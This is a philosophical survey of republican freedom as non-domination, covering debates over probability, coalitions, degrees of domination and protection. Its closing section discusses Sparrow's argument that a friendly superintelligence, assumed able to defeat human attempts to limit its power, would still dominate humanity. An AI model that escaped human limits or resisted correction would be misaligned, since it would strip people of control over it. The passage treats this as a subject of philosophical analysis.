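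Love's remedy also differs from Pettit's, because he wants the state to promote non-domination as far as possible. A government whose sole aim was to minimise domination would have a reason to place one person in bondage if that were the only way to free ten others. Love holds that a relationship of subordination that violates the right to freedom is never permissible. On her view, we could not accept such a relationship merely because it had benefits, which is how Gheaus justifies some domination in child-rearing.

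But Love also holds that some relationships in which one person has power over another don't violate the right to freedom. She can therefore allow that good parents do their children no wrong, provided she can explain why their power is rightful and a master's is not. Without that explanation, she can't settle hard cases by looking at either power alone or probability. The giant would be one such case, since he has claimed no authority over the villagers and no law has placed them under him.

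Love accepts that people who reject the moral assumptions of her conception can't use it to find out how free a society is. She also says it is one conception of freedom among many. So if a master would almost certainly never interfere with his slave, Carter could say that the slave had lost very few options, and Love could agree but still insist that the master had violated the slave's right to freedom.

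## Since 2017: the objection that no one could be free of such power

Like the imaginary gentle giant, ordinary people have power over others that they don't use. Any driver could run over a pedestrian, and a few customers in a café could easily throw out another. If a power to interfere makes people unfree however unlikely its holder is to use it, it seems nobody has ever been free. Republicans could then say that a citizen is freer than a slave only by comparing how likely each is to suffer interference, as their critics do.

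Gaus's example of the former Soviet general with nuclear missiles is one version of this objection, since the general already has the power to kill people who have never heard of him. Keith Dowding pressed another version in 2011, which philosophers call the coalition problem. However well the law protects us from each individual, a large enough group could combine against any one of us.

Moen points out that nobody could be protected against every possible combination of other people's wishes, and republicans don't ask for such protection. But they need a reason for setting some combinations aside, and if the reason is that those combinations are improbable, they have adopted their critics' view.

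### Simpson's argument from the power of the people

Pettit relies on the state to protect citizens from one another, mainly through the criminal law. He relies on the citizens to protect themselves from the state by being ready to resist it, through votes, protests and in the last resort revolution. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that citizens who are strong enough to hold back the state are also strong enough to overpower any one of themselves. His argument runs roughly as follows:

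1. A power to interfere with people makes them unfree unless something outside its holder's own will controls it.
2. The state has the power to interfere with every citizen.
3. Only the people can control the state.
4. No citizen can do this alone, so the people must have the power jointly, even while they are not using it.
5. Other groups whose members could act together must then have joint powers too.
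6. Some of these groups could interfere with any given person, and nothing outside their members' wills controls them all.
7. So everyone is unfree.

If a republican denies that people have joint powers before they start to act together, then the people have no power over the state, and the state makes everyone unfree. The denial is also implausible. Simpson borrows an example from Pettit, in which holidaymakers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. None of them could reach him alone, but together they could form a chain and pull him out, and this is true before anyone links arms.

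Simpson changes the example of the kindly master to show that joint powers can make people unfree. There are now three masters, and it takes two of them to interfere with the slave. Suppose that one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse. Either of the two could expose the slave to interference by changing her mind, so he depends on the goodwill of both. Now suppose that all three are benevolent. Two would have to change their minds, but only their goodwill protects the slave, so Simpson concludes that he is still unfree.

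Simpson gives a realistic version of the example. A young Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so no single attacker could hurt him. An angry Brahmin is looking for someone to join him in an attack, and the young man depends on the bystanders to refuse. Later, everyone in the village comes to believe that caste is wrong, and he fetches water without giving it a thought. Simpson argues that Pettit refuses to count convictions like the villagers' as protection, and so must say that the Dalit is still unfree.

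Simpson also argues that the slave of three benevolent masters would do well to flatter them, and Pettit takes such flattery as a sign of unfreedom. But flattery makes sense only while there is some real chance of an attack. The man in the example of the well fetches water without a thought for his neighbours, and he has no reason to flatter them even though they could still combine against him.

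The argument depends most on its first step, and Simpson rejects that step because he thinks people can be free. If he is right, freedom must sometimes depend on other people's good character, as older republicans believed when they stressed civic virtue. But if good character can protect the Dalit from his neighbours, we need some other reason to deny that it can protect a slave from his master. Simpson is sympathetic to the view that slavery is wrong because it subordinates people, not because it takes away their freedom.

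### Does domination need a single will?

A republican might accept that groups have joint powers but say that only a single person or an organised body, such as a state or a company, can dominate anyone. To test whether such an agent, B, dominates A, Simpson uses a test from Kolodny, who does not endorse it. We imagine that B wants to interfere with A, keep everyone else's wishes as they are, and ask whether B would succeed. The eager master's two colleagues each pass this test, since either could interfere by joining her. When all three are benevolent, none passes.

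The test avoids probability, and it has some merit. Pettit's original complaint was that the slave has to live by another's permission, and when it would take several people to harm someone, she doesn't need any particular person's permission. Simpson replies that an attack by a group is at least as worrying as an attack by one person. He adds that if the danger from groups is not a danger to freedom, republicans no longer have a complete account of freedom.

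His reply is strongest when applied to a village where caste is still powerful. Suppose that ten villagers would each join an attack on a Dalit man if two others started it, but nobody is angry enough to begin. No single change of mind would lead to an attack, so on Kolodny's test nobody dominates him, but republicans surely want to say that he is unfree.

Giving the victim a say in the group doesn't help either. Simpson points out that a gang member attacked by the others isn't free just because he had an equal vote, which they could also have ignored. Disapproval of violence might hold some of them back, but Simpson notes that disapproval alone fails to deter many people when they have something to gain. Somebody therefore has to be willing to punish the attackers, and the victim then depends on that person's will.

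### The kitchen knife

*The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018, in print 2019) begins with the chance that some group will acquire the means to take over even a republican state. That group would then have almost unlimited power over everyone. Pettit's bounded probabilism, which counts powers that nobody has yet only by their probability, seems a sufficient answer. Carter and Shnayderman object that if robustness is to differ from merely reducing probabilities, at least some very improbable takeovers must count. But Pettit never claimed that robustness differs in this respect, since he applies his stricter standard only to existing powers.

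The powers people already have are the greater difficulty. Someone could stab us in the street or push us under a train, and no reasonable state could make that impossible. Pettit can answer that the attacker could not do so with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman accept this answer for the sake of argument, because they read him as holding that the mere possibility of punishment removes impunity. But on that reading, a police force that solved one murder in a thousand would be enough to remove impunity. If impunity meant not actually being punished, some attackers would have it in any state, and everyone would again be unfree.

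List and Valentini's (2016) theory in *Freedom as independence* has no such answer, because it counts constraints as a source of unfreedom whether or not the people who impose them can do so with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman take a passage in which List and Valentini explain why a kindly master's slave is not free to take a nap, and replace the slave and his master with a man called Mark and his wife. Mark's wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. She has no wish to do so, just as the master has no wish to wake his slave. Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the slave is not free to take a nap, Mark is not free to take one either.

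The theory also cannot account for further losses of freedom. If the knife in the drawer already takes away all of Mark's freedom, he has none left to lose when his wife picks it up. On Carter's measure, he loses a tiny amount of freedom while she is well disposed and nearly all of it when she is about to strike.

List and Valentini could reply that the law permits a master to interfere but forbids Mark's wife from stabbing him. Carter and Shnayderman answer that the law permits her to do many other things that get in his way, such as reaching the bathroom before him, and permits his neighbour to mow the lawn while he is trying to sleep. If others' permission to interfere made Mark unfree, he would be unfree in many ordinary choices. List and Valentini also want to count every constraint that needs justifying as a source of unfreedom, and a power to kill one's husband hardly needs less justification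 than a power to wake one's slave.

A better reply is that Mark can lock his door, leave the house or call the police, who would take his side. The slave can do none of these things, and if he ran away, officials would bring him back. Mark and the slave therefore differ in what others are able to do to them over time, however unlikely it is that anyone would want to do it. This reply is only partial, because these options don't help Mark while he is asleep, and one successful attack would be enough.

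### Coalitions that have not formed

The simplest answer to Simpson is that an unformed coalition is only a potential power, which bounded probabilism discounts. The café customers then hardly affect anyone's freedom, because they are very unlikely to combine. This result is right, but it relies on probability. The answer also fits poorly with the case of the eager master, who needs only one colleague's consent. The slave already seems to be in the colleagues' power, however unlikely they are to consent.

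Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give a more careful answer. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of the people who live nearby could attack her successfully, but none could do so alone. Suppose two of them, B and C, would each like to attack her with somebody else. Lovett and Pettit deny that B and C are yet able to do so. Each must first know that the other wants to, and know that the other knows it, and they need an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet.

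On this view, a group has a joint power if its members would know about a shared wish to interfere as soon as they formed one, and would know how to act on it. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team. The group doesn't have to want to interfere, so three benevolent masters could be a capable team and dominate their slave. But most pairs of neighbours are not capable teams, partly because it is risky to ask a stranger to help with an attack.

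This allows Lovett and Pettit to reject the fifth step of Simpson's argument without denying that the people control the state. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that others will support them if they protest against a government that breaks the constitution, and civic groups know how to organise the protest. Someone who called for an attack on a passer-by would have no such support, because the norms that lead people to protest against the government would also lead them to oppose him.

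Lovett and Pettit illustrate their reply with two cafés. In an ordinary café today, the customers share no understanding that they would throw anybody out. In a southern American state in the early twentieth century, white customers might all have known that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the rest would help to force him out. Lovett and Pettit say that those customers dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee. Their reply therefore excludes many supposed cases of domination, such as the ordinary café, while still counting real ones like this.

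It is less clear that it does so without probability. Suppose that a man in a café tells a customer to get out, and needs at least two of the nine other people there to help. If each would independently join in with probability 0.5, he has a 98 per cent chance of getting enough help. In a second café, where that probability is 0.01, his chance is about 0.3 per cent. The people in the two cafés may be equally strong and sit equally close together. They differ in what they know about each other, but that is mainly how likely the others are to join in.

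Pettit could separate a single person's chance of succeeding from the chance that the person would want to try. But a group member's chance of success includes the chance that others will be willing. Republicans can still ignore how likely anyone is to start, but they have to consider how likely the rest are to follow, which depends on the rest's goodwill. Dowding had drawn a similar lesson in 2011, that if only actual coalitions dominate people, we can't tell from institutions alone who is free, and must also look at people's dispositions and what they expect of one another.

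Under this reply, some cases that republicans would rather exclude also still count as domination. Suppose three friends take a fourth walking in remote hills. If all three wanted to rob her, they would soon discover this because they talk all day, and they would hardly need a plan, so they are a capable team. If the police would probably never find out, the three seem to dominate her, however fond of her they are.

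This reply may also exclude other cases that republicans want to count as domination. Lovett and Pettit accept that the three masters might not yet be a capable team but could easily become one, and that the slave would then have good reason to be afraid. They say he has reason to fear because the masters will probably acquire a joint power, and deny that they already dominate him. Simpson had warned that a reply of this kind would separate domination from the need to please the powerful, and that need was Pettit's reason for caring about domination.

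### Domination only within a relationship

None of this helps with Gaus's general, who already has his missiles and needs no accomplices. According to *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, Frank Lovett (2010) and Christopher McCammon (2015) would not count him as a dominator, because they hold that domination requires an existing social relationship in which people take one another into account when deciding what to do. On this view, if Gaus can plan his life without considering the general, the general does not dominate him.

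This condition doesn't mention probability, and it explains why the general seems irrelevant to Gaus's freedom. But it also excludes people whom republicans have good reason to count as dominated. Suppose a hacker has copied a woman's private messages and could ruin her by publishing them. She has never heard of him and doesn't take him into account, but she is surely in his power. The article, drawing on Pettit, similarly argues that because someone can manipulate our options without our knowing, taking another person into account is a common symptom of domination but not part of what it is.

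The condition also makes a person's freedom depend on what he knows and believes about those with power over him. If the general wrote to Gaus about his hobby, Gaus might start to take him into account, and the letter would then have created a relationship of domination, although the missiles stayed where they were. If Gaus was so sure of the general's good nature that he threw the letter away, he would remain free. But a slave who was equally sure of his master could also stop taking him into account, and he would then count as free too. Lovett could answer that the slave still acts only with his master's permission, but in that sense Gaus also lives only with the general's permission.

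The condition also does little to exclude coalitions. Strangers in a park may have no relationship with the jogger, but neighbours, colleagues and relatives do, and they are often the people best placed to combine against someone.

### Institutions that disarm coalitions

Sandven (2020), in *Systemic domination, social institutions and the coalition problem*, agrees with Lovett and Pettit that not every possible coalition should count. But he thinks their conditions about what members of a group know make the idea of domination less useful for criticising society. He instead asks how social institutions affect what people can feasibly do, alone or together.

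This approach still counts the Dalit as dominated in a village where caste is powerful. If the police look away and custom allows it, an attack is feasible whether or not anyone has discussed it. The approach may also count as domination a case that Lovett and Pettit's account has trouble with. Governments that try to redistribute wealth often face the threat that investors will take their money abroad. Jaarte, in *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives*, argues that Pettit's account can't treat this threat as domination, because investors as a class are not usually an agent. They need not share a plan either, since each may leave because he expects the others to. On Sandven's approach, a republican could say that rules allowing money to leave at will give investors this power.

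Simpson's example is awkward for the approach because only the villagers' beliefs change. The police are as useless as before, but everyone now rejects caste. If "institutions" means courts and police, the Dalit is no freer than he was, which is hard to accept. If it includes his neighbours' new attitudes, their goodwill has helped to free him, and a republican must explain why a master's goodwill could never do the same.

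One possible explanation is that a social norm does not depend on any one person. A villager who went back to his old views would still face neighbours who might stop him or report him, whereas a master who changes his mind has nobody to stop him. This real difference doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to change, but it protects the Dalit only against a few villagers at a time. If republicans leave out the case in which most of the village turns on him, they seem to do so because it is so improbable. Simpson makes the same point about good government, which he says makes mob violence unlikely. Lovett and Pettit welcome the remark and say that government can raise the barriers to cooperation. But a barrier that works by making people unsure of finding accomplices also makes violence less likely.

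### Accepting that remote threats reduce freedom

*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* counts the general as a source of unfreedom and a sign of weak institutions, so it doesn't try to exclude him. It sets the coalition problem aside because a coalition's power is only potential, unlike the general's actual power.

The article counts only threats of interference that is intentional, could damage someone's standing as a citizen, and is possible without an upheaval in human psychology or society. None of these limits refers to probability, although the last could easily be used to exclude very unlikely threats. The general still counts as a threat, and so does OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, which Paul Sagar used in 2019 to extend Gaus's objection. OPEC could sharply raise the price of oil without having to consider the people who would suffer. Sagar thought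 it absurd that this mere possibility should make everyone in the world unfree. The article accepts that it does, and concludes that republicans should want a very different world economy.

This is the most consistent of the replies. It keeps every case that republicans want to keep, but it also keeps the cases that made the objection seem strong, and it gives a reader who sided with Gaus no new reason to change his mind. The article answers that unfreedom need not be everywhere, because good institutions could guard against many remote threats at once.

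To take missiles from a general, those institutions would need an international force stronger than his, and each citizen would have a far smaller share of control over it than over her own government. The article acknowledges that the more protections a global order fixes in advance, the fewer decisions it leaves to the citizens who are supposed to control the state. A probabilist could approve of the force if it were less likely than the general to misuse its weapons, but a republican would also have to show that the people it protected could control it.

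## Since 2019: degrees of domination and the return of probability

If a distant general and a slave's master both make other people less free, republicans need a way to say that the master does so much more. They also need to say when protection is good enough, since no state could remove every power to interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination reports general agreement that domination comes in degrees and that people can suffer it even if nobody has total power over them. But the degree of domination could depend on how much power a master has or on how probable interference is, and these two measures can rank the same two masters in opposite orders.

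### Intensity and extent

In *Republicanism*, Pettit distinguished the intensity of domination from its extent. Intensity depends on how easily, severely and freely one person could interfere with another, and extent depends on the number and importance of the choices at stake. An employer who can dismiss a worker on a whim, but has no say over her life outside work, dominates her intensely over a narrow range. A landlord who could forbid a tenant's visitors, pets and music, but would have to persuade a tribunal each time, dominates the tenant less intensely over a wider range.

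When two people dominate the same woman, it can be hard to say which of them dominates her more. Pettit's distinction ranks them clearly only when one person's power is at least as great as the other's in every respect and greater in some. Carter's measure always ranks them, because it turns each case into a number of combinations and a probability of prevention.

According to Moen, Pettit concedes that a lower probability of uncontrolled interference implies a less intense power, although he holds that the mere existence of the power makes a person unfree. Taken literally, this means that a master dominates his slave less intensely once the slave has charmed him. That is awkward for Pettit, who denies that charm can free anybody. He could avoid this by counting a fall in probability only when it comes from something that makes interference harder or gives the master more to lose by interfering.

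### Interference at a price

Pettit asks the state only to ensure that nobody can interfere with impunity, so cost is central to his account of protection. Moen quotes his phrase for the source of unfreedom, another person's "power of relatively costless interference". *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes a similar remark from 2011, that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who can close one "more or less without cost". The state can raise the cost by punishing people who interfere, or by giving others the means to protect themselves.

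Moen infers from this that a robber who receives an appropriate punishment has not made his victim unfree in the republican sense. She has lost her purse, but she keeps the status of someone whom others cannot rob with impunity. This is easier to accept about robbery than about murder, since no punishment gives a murder victim back any of her choices.

Punishment is also never certain. Pettit replies that it need only be sufficiently likely, in which case an unpunished crime is "a contingent occurrence" and does not reveal a systematic vulnerability. Whether a penalty deters can depend on how likely it is. Suppose the penalty for some interference is £50,000 and offenders have a 40 per cent chance of paying it. The expected cost is £20,000, which would deter a person who stood to gain £10,000, if he cared only about the average result. If the chance of paying fell to 4 per cent, the expected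 cost would be £2,000 and he would go ahead. Pettit gives no figure for the required probability, and calls this vagueness "regrettable" but inevitable.

### The eyeball test as a threshold

Under Pettit's eyeball test, protection is sufficient when people have no reason to fear or defer to one another. He adds that protection should be more effective against more serious interference. A one in a hundred chance that a neighbour will block the drive this year may be acceptable, but the same chance that he will commit murder is not.

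What counts as a reason for fear varies with local standards, because a precaution that seems sensible in one society may seem timid in another. A society in which wives routinely defer to their husbands may therefore regard that deference as good manners. Pettit partly guards against this by appealing to the society's most demanding standards, but even those may not be very demanding.

The test makes it hard to keep probability out of an account of domination. A good reason to fear something usually includes some chance that it will happen, and Moen takes Pettit to mean that punishment must be probable enough for people to feel assured. Pettit could answer that we may have reason to defer to a powerful person even when we have no reason to fear them, but the gentle giant example makes that hard to maintain.

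### Which attitudes can we ignore?

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) offer a more exact threshold. They want a definition of freedom that is useful for criticising societies and not "hopelessly demanding", but still counts the subject of a benevolent master as unfree.

In their model, B is deciding whether to do something, and A can first intervene by preventing her or by making the action less attractive. Intervening has a cost *c* for A. He places a value *v* on stopping her, which is negative if he would rather she went ahead, and he intervenes if *v* is greater than *c*. The cost describes A's circumstances, such as the penalty he would face, while *v* describes his psychology.

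Whether A dominates B does not depend on the actual value of *v*. We have to consider every attitude that would lead him to intervene, and ask whether we can reasonably ignore all of them. Ingham and Lovett compare two answers:

- **Strong republicanism:** we cannot ignore any attitude that is logically possible.
- **Moderate republicanism:** we can ignore an attitude if people would behave no differently once it became common knowledge that A did not have it.

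Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose two friends share a house, and the law would imprison either of them for holding the other captive. We can still imagine one of them being so determined to keep the other indoors that he would accept prison. On the strong view, that possibility alone makes the other unfree to go out, which means hardly anyone would ever be free. On the moderate view, we can ignore the possibility, because the friends would live exactly as before if it became common knowledge that neither was so determined.

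To stop the slave, by contrast, his master only has to get up, cross a hot lawn and speak to the foreman. If it became common knowledge that the master would never bother, the slave could stop flattering him. We therefore cannot ignore the possibility that the master would bother, so the master dominates the slave.

Moen summarises the moderate view as requiring common knowledge that people are generally punished for uncontrolled interference. This describes the usual case, but Ingham and Lovett's definition does not require punishment. In a perfectly competitive labour market, for example, a worker could immediately find an equally good job if her employer tried to dictate her clothes. The employer would gain nothing by trying, so he would not dominate her even if no law restrained him.

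### A husband who would never object

Ingham and Lovett deny that the probability of A's wanting to intervene determines whether he dominates B. They use the familiar case of a wife whom employers hesitate to hire because her husband has the legal power to stop her from working. She may be certain that he would never use it, but the employers' hesitation still gives her less reason to train for a career. Even if everyone knew that her husband was harmless, a school might not know that she knew that employers knew it. The school might then assume that she would consider its course pointless, and not invite her to apply.

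The example shows that the wife's own estimate of the danger cannot measure all the effects of her husband's power. Very small probabilities can also have large effects. An employer with two equally good candidates might reject the one whose husband could object, however unlikely he was to do so. But the employer is still responding to a probability, and Carter could count every job employers refuse her as a loss of negative freedom.

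The moderate view also helps the liberal side in another way. If it is already common knowledge that a master will never interfere, its becoming common knowledge would change nothing. We can therefore ignore his possible cruelty, and by this definition he does not dominate his slave. Ingham and Lovett say that the slave is unfree whether or not the master is benevolent, but that follows from their definition only if somebody is still unsure about the master or about what other people believe.

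The villagers who live near the gentle giant would also be free, provided they all knew they could trust him and knew that the others knew it. The woman whose messages a hacker has copied would be free too, if she has never heard of him and nobody else would act differently on learning that he will not publish them. Moderate republicanism therefore avoids implying that everyone is unfree partly by giving up the claim that people are unfree in the extreme cases that first divided republicans from liberals.

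### Two employers

An invented example illustrates the difference between measuring power and measuring probability. Employer A would lose nothing by dismissing a worker who criticises her, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that she would do it. Employer B would lose a month's profit by dismissing a critic, but there is a 10 per cent chance that he would do it anyway.

Employer A would dismiss a critic if she minded criticism at all, whereas employer B would have to mind it more than losing a month's profit. A is the worse master if we measure domination by what each could do and at what cost, but B is worse on Carter's measure, which counts the combinations of actions a worker can expect to keep. Suppose a worker can speak or keep quiet now, and stay in the job or leave it next month. She has four combinations, and her employer may block the one in which she speaks and then stays. The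 chance of this is 1% under A and 10% under B, so she can expect to keep 3.99 combinations under A and 3.9 under B.

To separate the two influences, we can suppose that each employer faced the other's costs:

| | Dismissal costs nothing | Dismissal costs a month's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that A would dismiss a critic | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that B would dismiss a critic | 40% | 10% |

The cost makes dismissal less likely whoever is in charge, but even without it, A's workers are less likely to be dismissed than B's because of A's attitude. A worker who cared only about keeping her job should choose A's firm over B's.

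A legislator might still have reason to deal with A's firm first. Suppose there is a one in four chance that A will sell the firm before anyone criticises the management, and that the buyer will have B's attitude. The chance that a critic in that firm loses her job is then

(0.75 × 0.01) + (0.25 × 0.40) = 0.1075

This is slightly higher than the 10 per cent chance in B's firm, so a probabilist would now agree that A's workers are worse off. The two measures conflict only if the workers can rely on A to stay and not change.

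If they can, Pettit's eyeball test seems to favour probability. B's workers have more reason to be afraid. They also have more to gain from flattery, which could lower their risk by up to ten percentage points, compared with one point in A's firm. A's workers may have more reason to avoid provoking her, because she could act on a change of attitude for nothing, but a probabilist would include the chance of provoking her in the workers' risk. Someone who insists that A is the worse master must therefore rely on her power itself, not on any extra reason it gives her workers to be afraid.

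### Moen's dilemma

In his 2020 thesis and a 2023 article, Moen argues that republicans in general must either accept the equivalent-judgments thesis or adopt an ideal of freedom that threatens pluralism, by which he means the variety of ways of life in a modern society.

His argument for the first half of the dilemma runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who has good reason to fear someone, or to defer to them, will probably suffer for displeasing them.
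2. There is therefore some combination of actions that the other person would probably prevent.
3. Protection that removes the reason for fear makes this combination available.
4. So institutions that enable people to pass the eyeball test also increase their overall negative freedom.

Legal protection of the basic liberties is the main example. As Moen explains, a law that stops people from blocking one another's movements takes some options away from everyone. But so many other freedoms depend on freedom of movement that both the people the law restrains and the people it protects will very likely have more options overall.

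Pettit thinks his eyeball test requires more protection than Rawls envisaged. Moen replies that Rawls also cared about self-respect, which Rawls thought normally depends on respect from others. Moen adds that people who cannot look others in the eye without fear probably lack that respect. If Moen is right, the eyeball test does not distinguish Pettit's republicanism from Rawls's liberalism either.

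The argument concerns which institutions to build, so it does not remove the disagreement about individuals such as the villager and the taxpayer, whom the two accounts rank in opposite orders. There is also a gap between the first and second steps, because people can fear things that leave nearly all their options open. A worker may dread a manager who humiliates staff in front of customers, even if he never prevents her from doing anything. Protecting her might matter a great deal for the eyeball test and very little for Carter's measure. Moen makes a good case that the institutions would be similar, but not that they must be the same.

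### Protection beyond the eyeball test

According to Moen, republicans can escape the equivalent-judgments thesis only by requiring protection that takes more options from people than it gives them. They might, for example, want extensive surveillance and security checks in public places even when an attack is improbable. He compares this to risk aversion, since people would give up some of their options to be surer of keeping the rest.

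He thinks such protection would also require more active citizens. Pettit asks citizens only for "virtual control" of their government, which means they can live as they like as long as they are ready to protest when "the red lights go on". Under a stricter republicanism, they would have to exercise active control by searching for abuses of power and checking that their neighbours were searching too.

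Active control could take away more freedom than it protects. Suppose a person can choose between two activities each evening of the week, which gives her 128 possible weeks. If she has to spend two fixed evenings watching officials, only 32 are left. Suppose also that without this effort there would be one chance in a hundred that officials would block all 128. Her expected loss would then be 1.28 possible weeks, while active control would take away 96.

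Few people would volunteer for this, so Moen argues that society would have to shape their preferences. Under its social norms, vigilant citizens would earn esteem and others would face their neighbours' disapproval. A musician who practised every evening, or a nun who had withdrawn from public life, would be failing in her duty. The state would then favour one view of the good life over others. Pettit wants the state to remain neutral between such views, so this half of the dilemma is a serious difficulty for him in particular.

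But republicans could demand somewhat more protection than Carter's measure recommends without demanding eternal vigilance. They could require employer A to pay a month's profit if she dismisses a critic. If she is as reliable as the example supposes, and certain to stay, this might take more options from her than it gives her workers, but it would not require anyone to take an interest in politics. Moen could answer that officials would have to enforce the rule and citizens would have to watch the officials. That is also true of the laws that liberals support, and one more labour law would hardly demand so much vigilance that people could no longer live as musicians or nuns.

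The dilemma is therefore most damaging to republicans who want to make protection as robust as possible. Their ideal may be unsuitable as a guide to policy, but Moen suggests that republicans can still use it to criticise citizens who take little part in politics.

### Protection and inclination

Republicans can accept that their account needs the probability of punishment without accepting that domination depends on the probability of interference. Suppose that dismissing a critic has an expected cost to employer B of £20,000, a month's profit, because she would have a 40 per cent chance of winning £50,000 from him in court. If the courts become more lenient and her chance falls to 4 per cent, the expected cost falls to £2,000. B's power has increased, although his attitude is the same. If his workers charm him instead, he becomes less likely to dismiss anyone, but the expected cost of doing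 so is still £20,000.

The probability of punishment thus measures how well the workers are protected, not what B is inclined to do. Ingham and Lovett's model represents the two separately, as *c* and *v*, so Pettit can consistently count protection and ignore inclination, as in the comparison of the guard and the charm.

Inclinations still matter when the two are separated, because whether a penalty is large enough depends on how much people want to interfere. Ingham and Lovett think we can normally ignore hardened criminals whom no penalty would deter. This seems reasonable mainly because there are so few of them. If a third of drivers were willing to go to prison for running over a cyclist, no cyclist could ignore them.

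Republicans can reply that the inclinations of people in general matter here, not those of the person who holds the power. Ingham and Lovett take a similar approach to Simpson's example of the Dalit at the well. If everyone believes that villagers typically enforce caste rules, the Dalit is unfree even if the villagers around him happen to have rejected caste. By the same reasoning, A's workers are not well protected merely because she is unusually tolerant.

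This preserves the republican verdict on charm, since nobody can change what employers are generally like by flattering one of them. But a probabilist will ask why we should judge A's workers by the typical employer when we know theirs is not typical. The republican has to answer that their freedom should not depend on her being an exception. This is the original objection to the kindly master, and separating *c* from *v* has made it clearer without giving the probabilist a new reason to accept it.

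### Degree and status in 2025 and 2026

Recent republican work treats freedom both as a matter of degree and as a status. Pettit writes in his 2026 paper that, in contemporary developments of Roman thought, any degree of domination makes a person less free. *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025) criticises Lovett for focusing too narrowly on the freedom of choices, and argues for also considering the freedom of persons, who count equally in relation to one another and to their government.

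These views are compatible if the status requires only that domination stay below some level. A citizen could then be a free person even though officials still had some discretion over her. Ingham and Lovett consider a concession of this kind at the end of their article. Someone has to decide whether to outlaw gambling, and republicans might accept that such discretion involves some domination. They would then have to weigh it against other goods, for example when deciding whether to make legislation slow and difficult. But weighing domination requires a measure of it, and a status that people either have or lack does not provide one.

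*Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi 2025) takes a different approach, using Gädeke's structural account of domination to answer some of Kolodny's objections to republicanism. On that account, the mere possibility of interference is not enough for domination. This could help explain why a master dominates his slave but a stranger with a knife does not dominate a passer-by. It would not by itself rank the two employers, since both have an employer's ordinary authority over their staff.

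Formal models offer scales for measuring domination. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) briefly connects Pettit's idea of domination with a high "influence coefficient", which represents how far one party can move another from what they would otherwise have done. This treats domination as a matter of degree, regardless of how likely anyone is to interfere. But the coefficient seems to leave out the penalties for interfering. An adviser who would lose his licence for misleading a client could have as much influence over her as one who could mislead her with impunity, and Pettit would say that only the second dominates her.

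*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) sets out a general measure of people's influence over outcomes, which includes the standard indices of voting power as special cases. These indices give the probability that a voter is decisive, meaning that the result depends on her vote. Suppose three people decide by majority. A voter is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote. The Banzhaf index, one of the standard indices, treats all four as equally likely, so it gives her a probability of one half. It would still be one half if the other two agreed 98 times in 100, although she would then be decisive in only 2 votes in 100.

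So a measure can use probability without forecasting what particular people will do. A republican could construct a similar index of domination by giving equal weight to every attitude an employer might have and calculating the share that would lead her to dismiss a critic. A would score higher than B, as republicans want. But the index would have the same problem as List's measure of robustness, because the score would depend on how we divided up the attitudes. To divide them non-arbitrarily, we would probably want to know how common each attitude is among employers.

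## Since 2023: whether a reliably benevolent AI would still dominate

Since 2023 philosophers have used an imagined artificial intelligence (AI) that far surpasses human beings to ask whether people could be free under a power that was almost certain never to harm them. We can find out how common an attitude is among employers because there are many of them, but there might only ever be one such AI, so nobody could find out how such systems usually treat people. However, its designers might be able to make it benevolent, whereas a slave has to accept whatever character his master has.

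### Sparrow's argument

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is a mind that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field. Some researchers fear that one could enslave or destroy humanity, and many of them have asked how to make it care about human interests, which they call the Friendly AI problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked in 1970 that "if we're lucky" computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that solving the Friendly AI problem would not make this prospect any more attractive, because the pets of kind owners are still pets.

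Sparrow starts from Pettit's 1997 definition of domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices. Like most people who write about superintelligence, he assumes that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. He then considers how its friendliness might still leave us free.

A friendly AI might interfere only when this served our interests. Sparrow answers that nothing would force it to limit itself in this way. A dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator if they cannot resist his decisions.

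The AI might also ask people what they wanted and then carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, since people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", which takes more than listening. A government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would consult us only as long as it chose to.

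Suppose the AI has carried out all 100 of the decisions that a city's residents have made. A mayor whom the voters could remove might have the same record. To find out whether the residents control the AI, we would need to know what it would do if it disagreed with them and they insisted. If it would do what it thought best, it has been treating their decisions as advice. A probabilist can say something similar, because she would ask how likely the AI was to block a decision it disliked, even if the residents never made one.

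Finally, the designers might guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but he still thinks we would be unfree, since the AI could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also thinks it would be risky to fix the AI's motives, because its idea of our interests might differ from ours. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to pursue AI research.

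Part of this case depends on doubts about the AI's friendliness. Sparrow predicts that people would pander to the AI to reduce the chance that it turned against them, and might live in fear that it eventually would. These are good reasons to avoid an AI that is only probably friendly. But if its friendliness were guaranteed and everybody knew this, pandering to it would be pointless. Sparrow's objection to a guaranteed friendly AI therefore rests on its power alone, like the republican objection to a perfectly reliable master.

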